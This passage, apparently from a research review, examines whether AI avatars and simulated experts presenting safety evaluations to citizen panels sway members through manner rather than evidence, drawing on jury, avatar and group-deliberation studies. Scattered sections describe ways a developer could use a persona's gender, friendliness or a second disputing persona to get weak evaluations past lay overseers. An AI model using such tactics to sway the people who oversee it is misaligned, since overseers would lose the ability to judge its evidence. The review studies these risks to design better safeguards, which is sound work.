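| Spoken avatar with text chatbot | 576 | Ratings did not track choices | More choices of low-packaging products |

In a German experiment published in 2025, 491 people each watched an AI avatar talk for a minute about gene therapy for color blindness. Viewers rated realistic avatars slightly higher than cartoon-like ones for expertise, integrity and benevolence. The researchers had expected the opposite because of the "uncanny valley", the unease that an almost-human figure is supposed to cause. The realistic avatars scored only 2.9 out of 5 for realism, so the result may not apply to faces that viewers cannot tell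 from real ones. Viewers also rated male avatars as more expert than female ones, so a sponsor could exploit the choice of gender too.

This is consistent with the experiments in which people preferred humans, since viewers can trust a realistic avatar more than a cartoon and still trust a person more than either. The eyewitness experiment described earlier fits less well, because its plainly artificial avatars got higher ratings than the filmed witnesses after adjustment for attractiveness.

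The experiments disagree more about influence. *AI Can Correct but Not Convince* tested short videos that corrected false health claims. Human and AI presenters both reduced belief in the false claim by about 25%, with no significant difference between them. But viewers found the human presenters more credible and were more willing to share their videos. Scientists did no better than influencers, and emotional delivery did no better than neutral.

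Wang, Wu and Ni (2026), in *The detachment of responsibility*, found that a synthetic speaker had less influence than a real one. They filmed a man, presented as either a doctor or a blogger, recommending screening for pancreatic cancer, and made an avatar of him that gave the same message. Viewers' intention to be screened averaged 5.80 out of 7 after the real man and 5.44 after the avatar. Viewers also considered the avatar less responsible for the accuracy and consequences of the advice, and this gap was nearly three times as large for the doctor as for the blogger.

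These two results may differ because the speakers asked different things of people. A viewer can drop a false belief because the correction makes sense, but someone considering scans and endoscopy for a disease they may not have relies more on the speaker's word. Wang and colleagues' explanation, that people want someone to answer for the advice, is therefore plausible. Their evidence is limited, because participants reported responsibility and intention in the same questionnaire, so either could have influenced the other. The sample was also small after the researchers excluded 75 of the 286 people who enrolled.

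*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared artificial speakers with each other. Participants talked about sustainability with one of four spoken avatars or a text chatbot, or had no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, simulations of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. Before and after, participants in a simulated shop chose between products with more or less packaging.

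The unnamed woman is the fairest comparison with the chatbot, because both had similar instructions and neither had a famous identity. People who talked to her chose about 0.4 more low-packaging products out of four than people who typed to the chatbot. Chatbot users chose no more of them than people who had no conversation. The experiment cannot show whether her face, her voice or the act of speaking made the difference. The content of the live conversations may also have differed, even though all the AI speakers had the same facts.

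None of the conversations detectably changed support for climate policies or willingness to donate. This is somewhat reassuring, because supporting a policy is closer to a panel's task than choosing shampoo is. But a panel that spends days with a persona would get far more exposure to it.

Credibility ratings again predicted influence poorly. The Greta Thunberg avatar had the largest advantage over the chatbot in influencing product choices, and credibility ratings accounted for almost none of that advantage.

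### What an AI label changes

People who know that a speaker is artificial often think less of it, but these experiments provide little evidence about the effect of the label itself. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the avatar videos carried the notice "This video was generated by AI", as Chinese rules require, and the human videos did not. The label, the synthetic face or both could have reduced people's intentions. To separate these effects, researchers would need to show the same avatar with and without the notice.

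The experiment with 1,059 people, also from Germany, comes closer because it used text. Participants read identical information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, credited to either a chatbot or a human scientist. They rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 and the chatbot's at 5.11, and found the information more credible when it was credited to the scientist (5.38 against 4.96). The attribution alone produced these gaps, but the human was a professor, so the gaps reflect both a preference for people and respect for the title.

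A general warning had less effect in a companion experiment with 508 people. Some participants read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be of poor quality, but this did not detectably change how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. More than half of all participants failed a question about whether they had received such information, but excluding them did not change the result. Panel members might also overlook a small notice in the corner of their screen.

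An audience can know that a speaker is artificial, as the Arizona court did, and still be influenced by it. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn told participants beforehand that the celebrity avatars were AI simulations, and the avatars still changed their product choices. Labeling a speaker as artificial may also affect members of the same panel differently. In the debunking experiment, people who tended to defer to AI showed no extra preference for human presenters.

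A panel most needs to know whether a label improves members' sensitivity to the strength of evidence or only makes them more sceptical of everything. These experiments can't show which, because none compared strong evidence with weak. A general discount could do as much harm as good. In the Brussels example, suppose a label takes six points off every score and the city still requires 65. The weak evaluation with the friendly persona falls from 66 to 60 and rightly fails, but the strong evaluation with the curt persona also fails, dropping from 70 to 64, although its evidence is as good as before.

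A label could instead name a person who answers for the testimony, but naming the author may not be enough. Wang and colleagues told everyone that the real man wrote the avatar's message, and viewers still held the avatar less responsible. They did not test what would happen if he had to appear and take questions himself.

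## Does group discussion correct the effect of presentation?

Group discussion can correct or magnify the effect of an expert's manner. It is more likely to magnify the effect when members are closely divided and nobody can prove who is right. Most of the experiments described so far could not show whether discussion does either, because they measured people who judged alone.

Discussion may well help. Members know different things, and someone who favors a system because its spokesperson seemed decent has to give the others a better reason. But if they all watched the same friendly video, they may all lean the same way before anyone speaks. Pooling opinions tends to cancel mistakes that differ from person to person, but not mistakes they share.

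Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, found fewer than 30 studies that had compared bias in individuals and groups, and no general pattern in the results. Groups were more biased than individuals in some studies, less biased in others and about equally biased in the rest. Greater bias in groups was the most common result, including in studies of jurors who considered things they should have ignored, such as a defendant's looks. But for seven of the 15 kinds of bias, the review had only one study each.

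### How a majority magnifies a small effect

To explain the mixed results, Kerr and colleagues used a model that the psychologist James Davis published in 1973. It starts with p, the share of people who would vote yes if they decided alone. In a panel of r people chosen at random, the chance that exactly k start out in favor is C(r, k) p^k (1 − p)^(r − k), where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from r. The model also uses d(k), the chance that a panel with k initial supporters ends up voting yes. Multiplying the two chances for each k and adding the results gives the share of panels that vote yes.

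d(k) sums up whatever happens in the discussion. In many experiments, including jury experiments, the side that starts with a majority usually wins. Suppose it always does, and a friendly persona raises individual support by ten points compared with a curt one. The table shows what the model then predicts for panels of 11. The first two rows use starting points that Kerr and colleagues discuss.

| Members in favor (curt, then friendly) | Effect on members | Panels in favor (curt, then friendly) | Effect on panels |
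|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, 55% | 10 points | 37%, 63% | 27 points |
| 5%, 15% | 10 points | 0%, 0.3% | under 1 point |
| 70%, 80% | 10 points | 92%, 99% | 7 points |

A few swayed members can change which side has the majority when opinion is evenly divided, but rarely when it is lopsided. Larger panels magnify the effect more. With 35 members, about the size of an average citizens' jury, the 27 points become roughly 45. That estimate is probably too high for real panels, because their members do much of their talking in small groups and can write a compromise instead of choosing yes or no.

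The model makes the results on likeable experts and death sentences a little less reassuring. If likeability has no effect on individual votes, majority voting can't create one, but those studies could easily have missed a five-point effect, which would grow to about 13 points in closely divided panels of 11.

Majority rule makes a panel respond more strongly than its individual members do to both evidence and charm. If 60% of members would approve a system after a strong evaluation and 40% after a weak one, about 75% of panels would approve it after the strong evaluation and 25% after the weak one. The gap grows from 20 points to about 50.

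When members care little about the outcome, or mainly want to avoid conflict, the group may ignore majorities, so that any view with at least one supporter is as likely to win as any other. In a panel of 11, this would almost eliminate the style effect, but also the quality effect.

### When one member can put the others right

On a mathematics problem, one person with the right answer can often convince everyone else. Kerr and colleagues describe Laughlin and Ellis's conditions for this. The group must agree on what makes an answer correct, have enough information to find it, and recognize it when someone presents it. The person who has the answer also needs the ability, time and motivation to explain it.

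Parts of an AI review meet these conditions. In the invented Brussels example, the weak evaluation left out homes with medical equipment, and anyone holding the full report can show this to the others. If each member of an 11-person panel has a 10% chance of noticing the omission, there is a 69% chance that at least one of them will. Nobody can prove in the same way that a system is safe enough to use, so the majority is more likely to settle that question. A panel may therefore be good at catching a persona's false statement but poor at resisting the persona's general air of competence.

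Members may also fail to mention what they know. Experiments by Stasser and others found that information held by only one member is less likely to come up in discussion than information everyone has. A nurse on the panel might know why the missing homes matter but say nothing, assuming that the engineers had dealt with the problem.

Group discussion sometimes favors the wrong answer. Tindale and colleagues gave four-person groups problems in which people often rate two things together as more likely than one of them alone, which is impossible. When two members started with the right answer and two with the wrong one, only 31% of groups got it right. Even when three of the four started with the right answer, most groups got it wrong. An argument that only sounds right can evidently persuade people who had the right answer, and a sponsor's persona could make such an argument.

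### An obnoxious lawyer

A 1978 study by Kaplan and Miller, which Kerr and colleagues reanalyzed, is the experiment most relevant to a speaker's manner. Mock jurors followed a reenacted trial for attempted manslaughter. In one version the defense lawyer was obnoxious and kept causing delays, and in another the prosecutor behaved this way. The evidence was identical in both. Before discussion, jurors thought the defendant guiltier when his lawyer was obnoxious. After ten minutes of discussion in groups of 12, the lawyers' behavior no longer made a significant difference.

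Kaplan argued that discussion reduced the bias because jurors know they should ignore a lawyer's manners, so they discuss the evidence, which then dominates their judgment. Kerr and colleagues pointed out that the study used one very strong case and one very weak one. Opinion on each was so lopsided that a simple majority process would have reduced the bias anyway.

The two explanations predict different results for a close case, and *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries* (Kerr, Niedermeier and Kaplan, 1999) tested this using prejudicial publicity about a trial. Juries were less biased than individual jurors when the case was lopsided and more biased when it was close, as the majority model predicts. Kaplan's involvement makes the result more credible, because his own explanation did worse. The study tested publicity rather than a speaker's manner, but the model doesn't distinguish between sources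 of bias. A city is unlikely to convene a panel when the answer is obvious, so the close case is probably the better guide.

Presentation might also change how a group argues. In MacCoun's *Emergence of Extralegal Bias During Jury Deliberation* (1990), a defendant's looks influenced mock jurors' judgments only after they had deliberated. Kerr and colleagues looked at the juries that had started evenly split. All four with an attractive defendant acquitted, compared with three of the ten with an unattractive one. Split juries usually give a defendant the benefit of the doubt, and these jurors may have withheld it from the unattractive defendant. With so few juries, the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a panel might give a simulated expert with a pleasant persona the benefit of the doubt on the points the panel cannot resolve.

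### Talking too early

Jurors traditionally hear all the evidence before discussing it, but members of a citizens' assembly talk throughout the learning phase, so they could agree on a view of the developer's persona before any critic has spoken.

Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* summarizes a jury simulation in which Kerr and Jung let some mock jurors discuss the case after the plaintiff's side had finished and before the defense began. The opportunity to talk biased the juries' verdicts, even though earlier research in real courts had generally found the practice harmless.

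One member's bias can also spread to the others. Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder* describes research on pretrial publicity in which jurors who had seen no publicity picked up a bias from jurors who had. Something similar could happen if members question a live persona privately and one comes back with a wrong but reassuring answer. But members who compare their private conversations might discover that the persona told them different things.

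### What real jurors do with experts

Ivkovic and Hans (2003), in *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony*, interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials and concluded that jurors consider both the expert and the testimony. Critics often say that jurors judge experts mainly on personal characteristics. Recordings are a useful check on jurors' self-reports.

The Arizona Jury Project filmed 50 real civil juries as they deliberated. In the American Bar Foundation's *How Civil Juries Really Decide Cases* (2007), the project's leader, Shari Diamond, describes jurors who work hard to understand the facts. Most of their statements favored neither side and were about procedure or working out what had happened.

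Arizona also lets jurors submit questions during the trial, and the researchers analyzed 829 of them. Jurors questioned almost half of the experts, mostly about the substance of their testimony. In about a quarter of all questions, jurors asked for clarification, such as what a psychologist meant by "reasonable psychological probability". In nearly half, they tried to check a witness's account against other information. For example, a juror asked whether a car had an airbag, because an inflated airbag would indicate a faster crash.

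The jurors also watched people closely. One plaintiff had warned that she might need to walk around during the trial, and the jurors noticed that she never left her chair. This was a sensible use of demeanor because they were checking a specific claim against what they saw. Other jurors complained that the lawyers talked down to them, and one called the whole trial "theater".

These counts do not separate talk about an expert's manner from talk about the expert's evidence. The ABA Journal's *A Peek into the Jury Room* reports that the researchers had to promise that nobody else would see the tapes, so outsiders cannot count the two separately. Even if the jurors talked almost entirely about evidence, the expert's manner could still have affected them. A juror who trusts an expert for being pleasant may defend the expert's opinion with the expert's own facts and never mention manner.

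The recordings raise some doubt about the majority model, in which each member arrives with a preference. The Arizona jurors often had not quite decided what they wanted, and most early calls for a vote failed. Discussion can improve a judgment more when people have not yet taken sides.

Jurors also brought their own knowledge. About 13% said something in their occupation was relevant to the case, so a jury might include a nurse in a malpractice trial or an engineer in a car accident trial. Diamond sees this knowledge as a resource, but also as a risk because nobody cross-examines a juror. An AI review could likewise benefit from a member who has worked in an emergency room or at a power company. But about half of the Arizona cases concerned motor vehicles, which most jurors understand far better than they would an evaluation of an AI model.

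### Experts in citizens' assemblies

Human experts in citizens' assemblies would be a closer comparison than experts in court, but there is little experimental evidence on whether their delivery sways members. Much of the debate is about who gets to speak. In a 2019 event notice, the RSA, a British charity, asked who chooses the experts and how to stop them from "taking over". An organizer who invites only one side's experts can bias an assembly even if its members discuss the testimony well.

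Members can partly check that choice by asking their own questions. A student assembly at MIT spent an hour preparing questions for an expert panel, with help from AI personas.

### The empty chair at MIT

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) brought AI personas into a three-day assembly of 19 undergraduates who were recommending ways to make their campus more sustainable. The students had signed up because the subject interested them, and the assembly included no university staff or local business owners. Students at an earlier assembly had tried to play the roles of such absent people and found it difficult.

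The students split into four groups and spent half an hour drafting questions while software transcribed their conversation. GPT-4o then used the transcript to create three personas of people whom the assembly's decisions might affect. Each had a job, an income, political views and a life story, and at least one had little interest in sustainability. For each persona, the model wrote about 150 words on what that person agreed with in the conversation, and another 150 or so on what they disagreed with and found missing. In the second half hour, each group chose a persona, discussed its objections, and could have the persona suggest a question for the experts.

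On what appears to be a seven-point scale, students rated the activity 5.6 for usefulness and 6.2 for starting discussion about missing perspectives. They especially valued the objections, which someone called "blind spots on demand". Groups adopted a few of the suggested questions about costs to small businesses but rejected most of the others, and students found some too general or repetitive. Students' self-reported empathy for people who disagreed with them rose from 4.8 to 5.5, but they had also taken part in other discussions that day, and the study had no control group.

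The personas' invented life stories may themselves have been persuasive. One student said that a persona's background made it seem like "a real person that has a real problem", and another wanted to hear from a business owner who resembled "people like my mom". A made-up biography is not evidence of what business owners think, but it could give an objection more weight. One student proposed dropping the characters and having the tool just "bring up missing points". Comparing that version with the original would show how much the biographies matter, but Fulay and Roy did not test it. They also instructed the model not to be "overly polite or positive", a single line that helped set the manner of every persona.

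The students sometimes disagreed with personas that seemed self-interested. They worried more that organizers might rely on AI and stop inviting the people it imitates. One student warned that the tool could "stifle diverse voices". Fulay and Roy share this concern, and note that language models tend to be less accurate about minority views and can turn groups into caricatures. They did not ask any real business owners or university staff whether the personas represented them well.

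These personas were invented members of the public, so they spoke about their interests and experience. A simulated expert would ask a panel to trust technical claims, which are harder for members to judge from their own experience.

### Giving the absent a voice

*Filling the Empty Chair* (Blom, 2025), a master's thesis written with Rotterdam's city government, describes personas that listened and talked in policy discussions. Civil servants found that the personas challenged their assumptions about what communities needed, but worried about accuracy and about losing direct contact with residents. Personas built from detailed interviews preserved people's views fairly well, but the city's usual records did not contain enough information to build a good one.

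Spoken conversation engaged people more than text did. That could help a panel pay attention, or it could make members trust a persona more than they should, and the project does not show which. Blom both designed and evaluated the system, and recruited interviewees through personal contacts, so these findings are preliminary.

*Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real people instead of synthetic voices. The researchers interviewed 90 Americans about the minimum wage and about hiring foreign workers. Users of the software write a policy, and an AI model predicts how much each interviewee would support it. Users can then hear clips of the interviewees explaining their views. In an experiment with 44 students who each worked alone, those who had the clips and written summaries reported better perspective-taking than those who saw only the predicted levels of support.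 Their proposals also acknowledged more points of view. The comparison group had no explanations, so the improvement may have come from the interviewees' reasons rather than their voices.

The problem of who controls the testimony remains even when the voices are real. The model's predictions matched what interviewees had said about the original policies 82% of the time, and the software picked clips to support whatever the model predicted. When a prediction is wrong, users may hear a real person seem to defend a policy they oppose.

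AI can also mediate a discussion and draft the group's conclusions. Ravi and colleagues cite research by Tessler and others in which participants often preferred an AI's consensus statements to those of human mediators, finding them clearer and more impartial. A clear statement may still slant what the group meant, and members who are tired and pleased to have reached agreement may not check for this.

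### Where a persona could help a panel

A persona could be most useful when nobody on the panel would otherwise raise a true and important point. In the earlier calculation, 31% of panels would have no member who noticed that the developer had left out homes with medical equipment. A persona of someone who depends on a ventilator might ask whether the tests had covered such homes. Members could then check the evaluation report, and the answer would not depend on how sympathetic the character was or whether such a person existed.

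A persona also has the advantage of being always available. If the system under review is real, unlike the one in Brussels, a persona with access to the technical documents could answer many of the members' questions between sessions, including ones a shy member would not ask in front of the others. This helps most when the answer cites a page the whole group can read, because a single member can then correct a mistaken majority.

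## Which courtroom safeguards work against persuasive presentation?

Nobody has shown that a courtroom safeguard stops jurors from responding to an expert's manner, partly because judges and rule-makers designed most safeguards to deal with bad science. In experiments, most safeguards either make jurors doubt experts in general or have little effect. Two have helped jurors tell sound research from flawed research: a detailed cross-examination about a missing control group, and an opposing expert who used a visual aid to explain the flaws.

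A safeguard can make people more sceptical without making them better at telling sound evidence from flawed, as the AI label did in the Brussels example when it took six points off every score. Researchers can't distinguish these effects if they test only flawed evidence, so they have to test both kinds, with and without the safeguard. They would also have to vary the expert's manner to find out whether the safeguard protects against charm. None of the experiments below did all of this.

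### Judges as gatekeepers

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a US federal judge decides whether an expert may testify. For decades, many judges admitted a method if scientists in the field generally accepted it, a test that came from a 1923 case about an early lie detector. The Supreme Court replaced that test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which requires judges to check that expert testimony is relevant and reliable. The Court suggested asking whether anyone could test the theory and prove it false, whether other scientists had reviewed the work, how often the method goes wrong, and whether the field accepts it.

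Since 2000, Rule 702 has required expert testimony to rest on enough facts or data, use reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. A December 2023 amendment, listed in Carolina Academic Press' *2023-24 Supplement to Evidence* (2023), stresses that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony probably meets these conditions.

These requirements all concern the expert's competence and method. They give a judge no reason to consider whether the expert smiles, and the judge may rule on written material before the expert appears. Screening could still limit the effect of charm. In the Brussels example, excluding the weak evaluation would prevent the friendly persona from getting it approved.

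Judges seem poor at spotting weak research. *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments* (Austin, 2013) describes an experiment that Kovera and McAuliff ran with Florida judges in 2000. The judges read about an expert's study in a sexual harassment case. Some read a sound version, while others read one that lacked a control group, contained a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or let the experimenter's expectations influence the result. The judges were about equally willing to admit each version. When judges rejected the testimony, no more than 13% mentioned its actual flaw. Judges with some scientific training did better.

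Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* summarizes a later experiment with a similar result. Chorn and Kovera (2019) asked 111 judges about an expert psychologist who had tested a person's intelligence. The judges' decisions did not depend on whether the test was reliable or whether the psychologist had expected a particular score.

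Lawyers could alert a judge to such problems by objecting. But in the research that Austin reviews, 95% of lawyers said they would try to exclude the harassment expert, whether or not the study was sound. Objections this routine give the judge almost no information about the study's quality.

Daubert may have made judges stricter without making them much better at telling reliable expert testimony from unreliable. In a 1991 survey of federal judges, 75% said they had admitted the expert testimony in their last civil trial, and by 1998 this had fallen to 59%. When judges explained why they excluded an expert, they cited problems with scientific validity only about 18% of the time. They were much more likely to say that the testimony was irrelevant or the expert unqualified. These figures rely on judges' own accounts. A separate analysis of 693 appeals in criminal cases found no clear change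 in admission rates after Daubert.

Screening can also backfire. Austin cites a finding by Schweitzer and Saks that mock jurors were less critical of scientific evidence in a trial than outside one, perhaps because they assumed a judge had already checked it. Members of a lay oversight body may make the same assumption about any expert the organizers present. If the organizers only checked that the persona worked properly, its evidence would gain credibility even though nobody had verified it.

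### Excluding what is unfairly prejudicial

Rule 403 offers limited protection against persuasive presentation. It lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value. That standard favors admission, so judges will usually admit useful evidence that has some power to mislead.

The rule works best on something a judge can remove, such as a gruesome photograph. A human expert's pleasantness is present throughout the testimony, and a judge could hardly exclude a sound opinion because the expert is too likeable. With a recorded persona, it would at least be possible to demand a version with a plainer voice.

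Removing prejudicial material beforehand is probably better than trying to undo its effect. In several experiments that Austin reviews, jurors failed to follow instructions to disregard inadmissible evidence or pretrial publicity. This research includes no comparable test for a charming witness, but someone who already likes an expert may find that liking just as hard to set aside.

### Cross-examination

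In cross-examination, the opposing lawyer questions the expert in front of the jury. In Daubert, the Supreme Court relied on cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instructions to deal with weak testimony that a judge lets through. Cross-examination helps jurors tell weak testimony from strong only if the lawyer finds the flaw and asks about it, and the jurors understand why it matters.

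The best evidence that cross-examination can work comes from an experiment that Austin and Kovera published in 2015. Undergraduates heard an expert on eyewitness memory whose research either had or lacked a control group. The lawyer then either asked detailed questions about the research method or only attacked the expert's credentials. Students who heard the detailed questions rated the research with a control group as more valid than the research without one. Those who heard the attack on credentials rated both highly.

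This result is limited because the questions seem to have strengthened a judgment students could already partly make. According to Austin, they showed some ability to recognize the missing control group without help. As psychology students, they may also have learned about control groups in class.

So far, cross-examination has not helped jurors recognize flaws that are harder to spot. In an experiment Chorn and Kovera reported in 2019, 192 mock jurors watched a trial about an intelligence test. In one version, the expert admitted under detailed questioning that her expectations might have biased the results, because she had tested only children whom school officials thought needed remedial classes. Although the admission was explicit, the questioning did not help jurors judge the test's quality. According to Austin's account, it made no difference whether a judge or a lawyer asked the informed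 questions. The jurors were split among several versions of the trial, so a small benefit could have gone undetected.

The lawyers' part of the task is also difficult. In Austin's companion study, 95 attorneys rated a less reliable intelligence test as scientifically weaker but did not write questions that would expose its low reliability, though some wrote questions about the psychologist's expectations.

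Cross-examination can also distort jurors' judgment. In a 1990 experiment by Kassin and colleagues, a lawyer opened with a question that implied something damaging about an expert's credibility. Jurors rated the expert lower even when the expert denied the implication or the lawyer withdrew the question after an objection. The same tactic did not reduce the credibility of the alleged rape victim in the trial, which suggests that experts may be especially vulnerable to it.

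Questioning an expert's evidence can reduce its influence more than questioning the expert's credibility. Krauss and Sales (2001) compared the two approaches using an earlier version of the murder case later used in the likeability research. Jurors rated the defendant as less dangerous when the questions challenged the reliability of the psychologist's prediction than when they challenged the psychologist's general credibility. However, the experiment did not vary the quality of the evidence, so jurors may simply have become more sceptical rather than better at judging it.

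That murder case also provides a little evidence about manner. Younan and Martire kept cross-examination in the transcript, and experts were still penalized for being dislikeable. Cross-examination could have reduced or increased that penalty, but we can't tell because nobody read a version without it.

### A second expert

An opposing expert can point out flaws that a lawyer would miss. Levett and Kovera (2008) tested whether this helps jurors. Mock jurors read a trial about alleged child sexual abuse in which the defense expert's research was sound, lacked a control group, or contained a confound. In some versions, a prosecution expert disagreed without discussing the research method, while in others the expert explained what was wrong with it.

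Jurors became more likely to convict whenever an opposing expert testified, whether or not the original research was sound. Even a direct critique of the method did not help them identify the flaws. This is the clearest example of a safeguard that made jurors more sceptical in general without helping them distinguish sound research from flawed research.

Kovera's explanation in *Expert Evidence* is that disagreement between experts reminds jurors that lawyers can hire experts to say what they want, and suggests that scientists have not reached a consensus. Jurors can draw both conclusions without following the argument. A company with weak evidence could exploit this by having a second persona dispute a sound independent report. The persona would not need to win the argument as long as the experts appeared to disagree.

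A follow-up experiment in 2009 was slightly more encouraging. When the second expert discussed the research method, jurors rated a study with a control group as more valid than one without. But this improvement did not carry over to their verdicts.

*Educating Jurors about Forensic Evidence* (Eastwood and Caldwell, 2015) found that mock jurors acquitted more often when a defense expert explained the limits of hair evidence. All 155 jurors had heard another expert overstate what that evidence could prove in a sexual assault case, so the shift toward acquittal was appropriate. But the study did not include a version in which the hair evidence was presented accurately, so it cannot show whether the defense expert would also have made jurors doubt sound testimony.

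The most promising result is from Jones and Kovera (2015). The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* reports that an opposing expert did help jurors when a visual demonstration showed them the flaws in the other expert's study and how those flaws undermined its conclusions. So the same critique may fail or succeed depending on how clearly the expert presents it. Because a good diagram, unlike a smile, can make jurors more sensitive to the quality of the evidence, not all persuasive presentation should be treated as a danger.

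### Can an expert correct for manner?

Valez and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Kovera and others that tested whether expert testimony changes how jurors respond to another witness's manner. In it, a child testified about sexual abuse and was either calm and confident or emotional and confused. In some versions, an expert explained that abused children tend to be emotional and uncertain.

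Jurors who heard the expert describe the research once, or even twice, still found the calm child more credible. Jurors found the emotional child more credible and convicted more often only when the expert connected the research to the particular child.

General information about manner had little effect on the jurors until someone applied it to the case. A general warning that friendly personas can mislead people might fail for the same reason, but pointing to a specific friendly answer and naming the test result it left out may help. The finding does not show that the jurors became better at detecting the truth. They may just have replaced one belief about demeanor with another, and demeanor is a poor guide either way.

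Jurors may disregard even a specific explanation. In Chorn and Kovera's experiment, the expert connected the ideas of reliability and bias directly to the intelligence test, but jurors still did not use those ideas.

### Instructions from the judge

Judges instruct jurors on what the law requires and how to treat certain evidence. In Daubert, the Supreme Court suggested careful instruction on the burden of proof, meaning which side must prove its case and how convincingly. Such an instruction can change how sure jurors need to be before convicting, but it does not teach them to recognize a bad study. Many jurors also do not understand it. In one survey of people called for jury duty, fewer than a third of those who had served on criminal cases knew which side had to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

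Instructions about the evidence itself might do better, though the closest research found no benefit from one such instruction. The Telfaire instruction tells jurors what to consider when deciding whether to believe an eyewitness. In a 1990 experiment, it did not affect verdicts or make jurors more sensitive to whether the witness had seen the crime clearly. Expert testimony on the same subject did make them more sensitive.

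The timing of an instruction may affect how well it works. In a 1996 study, jurors became more sensitive to the viewing conditions when they heard the instruction before the evidence, but only more sceptical of the eyewitness in general when they heard it afterwards. Jurors who know beforehand what to look for can assess the testimony as they hear it instead of having to reconstruct it from memory. The benefit was inconsistent, and in a second experiment the instruction again increased only scepticism.

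Several teams have made jury instructions easier to understand by using shorter sentences, common words and fewer negatives. When Austin reviewed the subject in 2013, nobody had published a test of instructions about scientific validity. In Eastwood and Caldwell's later experiment on invalid hair evidence, instructions did not change verdicts.

American judges often tell jurors to consider a witness's demeanor. With a simulated expert, this instruction would be counterproductive because it would draw people's attention to a manner the sponsor chose.

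### The expert whom both sides pay

Jurors sometimes try to correct for an expert's motives themselves. *Hired Gun Effect* (Cooper and Neuhaus, 2000) reports three experiments, including the one on jargon and fees described earlier. In the other two, jurors neither liked nor believed an expert who both charged a high fee and testified often.

Jurors' distrust of highly paid experts is a rough safeguard. An expert who lives on court fees has a motive to please the lawyers who pay them, but a highly paid specialist may also be right. Because jurors are reacting to the person rather than the research, they can reject strong evidence along with weak.

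Suspicion of paid, professional witnesses may also fail to protect people from a simulated expert. A persona receives no fee, although its sponsor may have paid a great deal to develop it, and it can repeat the same testimony to hundreds of panels without seeming like a professional witness. Panel members would have the same reason for suspicion only if someone told them about the sponsor's spending and the repeated testimony.

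### Experts the court chooses

Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets a judge appoint a neutral expert, whom both sides may question. Jurors then don't have to guess which side's expert is biased. If they trust neutral experts more, and those experts are more accurate, the trust is justified.

In *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991) showed 686 registered voters a reenacted rape trial. These mock jurors gave a court-appointed expert no more weight than an expert who testified for one side. After deliberation, they also responded less to what the court's expert had said. This is a concern for citizens' assemblies, whose organizers usually provide the experts. Perhaps people examine testimony less closely when nobody has an obvious reason to attack it, but the experiment does not establish that this is why.

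In *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert*, Cooper and Hall (2000) had mock jurors hear two medical experts disagree about injuries from a car accident. Some jurors also heard a third expert, whom the court had appointed. Those jurors sided with the court's expert unless that expert favored a corporation that was being sued.

The two results may differ because Cooper and Hall's neutral expert broke a tie. This left two experts against one, so jurors could have been siding with the majority rather than trusting the expert because the court had appointed them. The exception for corporations matters if a neutral expert finds that an AI company's system is safe, since a panel might discount that opinion because it helps the company. Neither study compared sound and flawed versions of the neutral expert's testimony, so neither measured sensitivity to its quality.

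### Experts who testify together

Another approach is concurrent testimony, or "hot tubbing". The opposing experts first meet without their lawyers and write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. They then appear together to discuss only the disagreements, and can question each other before the judge and lawyers question them. In principle, this should make it harder to manufacture a dispute. According to the Civil Jury Project's *Back to Back Experts Fact Sheet* (2016), the method is common in Australia, but not in jury trials.

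*Mental state at time of offense in the hot tub* (Krauss, Gongola and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of hearing experts together on 150 people who had been called for jury duty, using a case about whether the defendant was legally insane. The joint format did not improve comprehension or change verdicts, and neither did telling jurors that the court had appointed the experts. Jurors' existing attitudes to the insanity defense mattered more. The joint format did make experts who favored the defense seem more credible. Since comprehension did not improve, the format itself may have caused this, though the study was too small to rule out modest benefits.

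Joint testimony does not seem to make experts less partisan either. Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) had clinicians and doctoral students evaluate a defendant for the prosecution, the defense or the court. The prosecution's experts considered the defendant much more responsible than the defense's experts did, and testifying together rather than separately did not appear to bring their opinions closer. Part of this gap reflects what the experts already believed, because the researchers had grouped them by their existing attitudes. Only 48 of the original 93 participants completed the testimony stage.

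### Experts who do not know who hired them

A blinded expert reviews a case without knowing which side requested the review. An intermediary chooses and pays the expert, so the expert cannot slant the opinion to please the client. Unlike a warning to jurors, blinding changes how the expert forms the opinion.

Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, showed 275 mock jurors an online video of a malpractice trial with a medical expert on each side. When one expert was blinded, jurors found that expert more credible, and the odds of a verdict for that expert's side doubled. Without a blinded expert, 46% of jurors found negligence. At those odds, a blinded plaintiff's expert would raise this to about 63%, and a blinded defense expert would lower it to about 30%.

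That is an unusually large effect on decisions. But the researchers wrote the case so that the doctor was negligent, which means a blinded expert for the defense moved jurors away from the right answer about as strongly as one for the patient moved them towards it. The label increased trust in the expert whether the opinion was right or wrong, so the experiment does not show that it made jurors more sensitive to the difference.

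Extra trust in blinded experts could be reasonable if blinding makes them more accurate. But blinding would lose much of its value if a company could request several reviews and reveal only the favorable one. If each blinded reviewer has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a weak safety evaluation, and the company asks five independent reviewers, there is a 67% chance that at least one will approve it. The panel needs to know how many reviews the company requested and how the favorable reviewer was chosen.

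Blinding also has to apply to whoever forms the opinion. A persona that reads out a blinded reviewer's report could benefit from the blinding, but the sponsor would still control the persona's face, voice and emphasis.

### A rule for diagrams and animations

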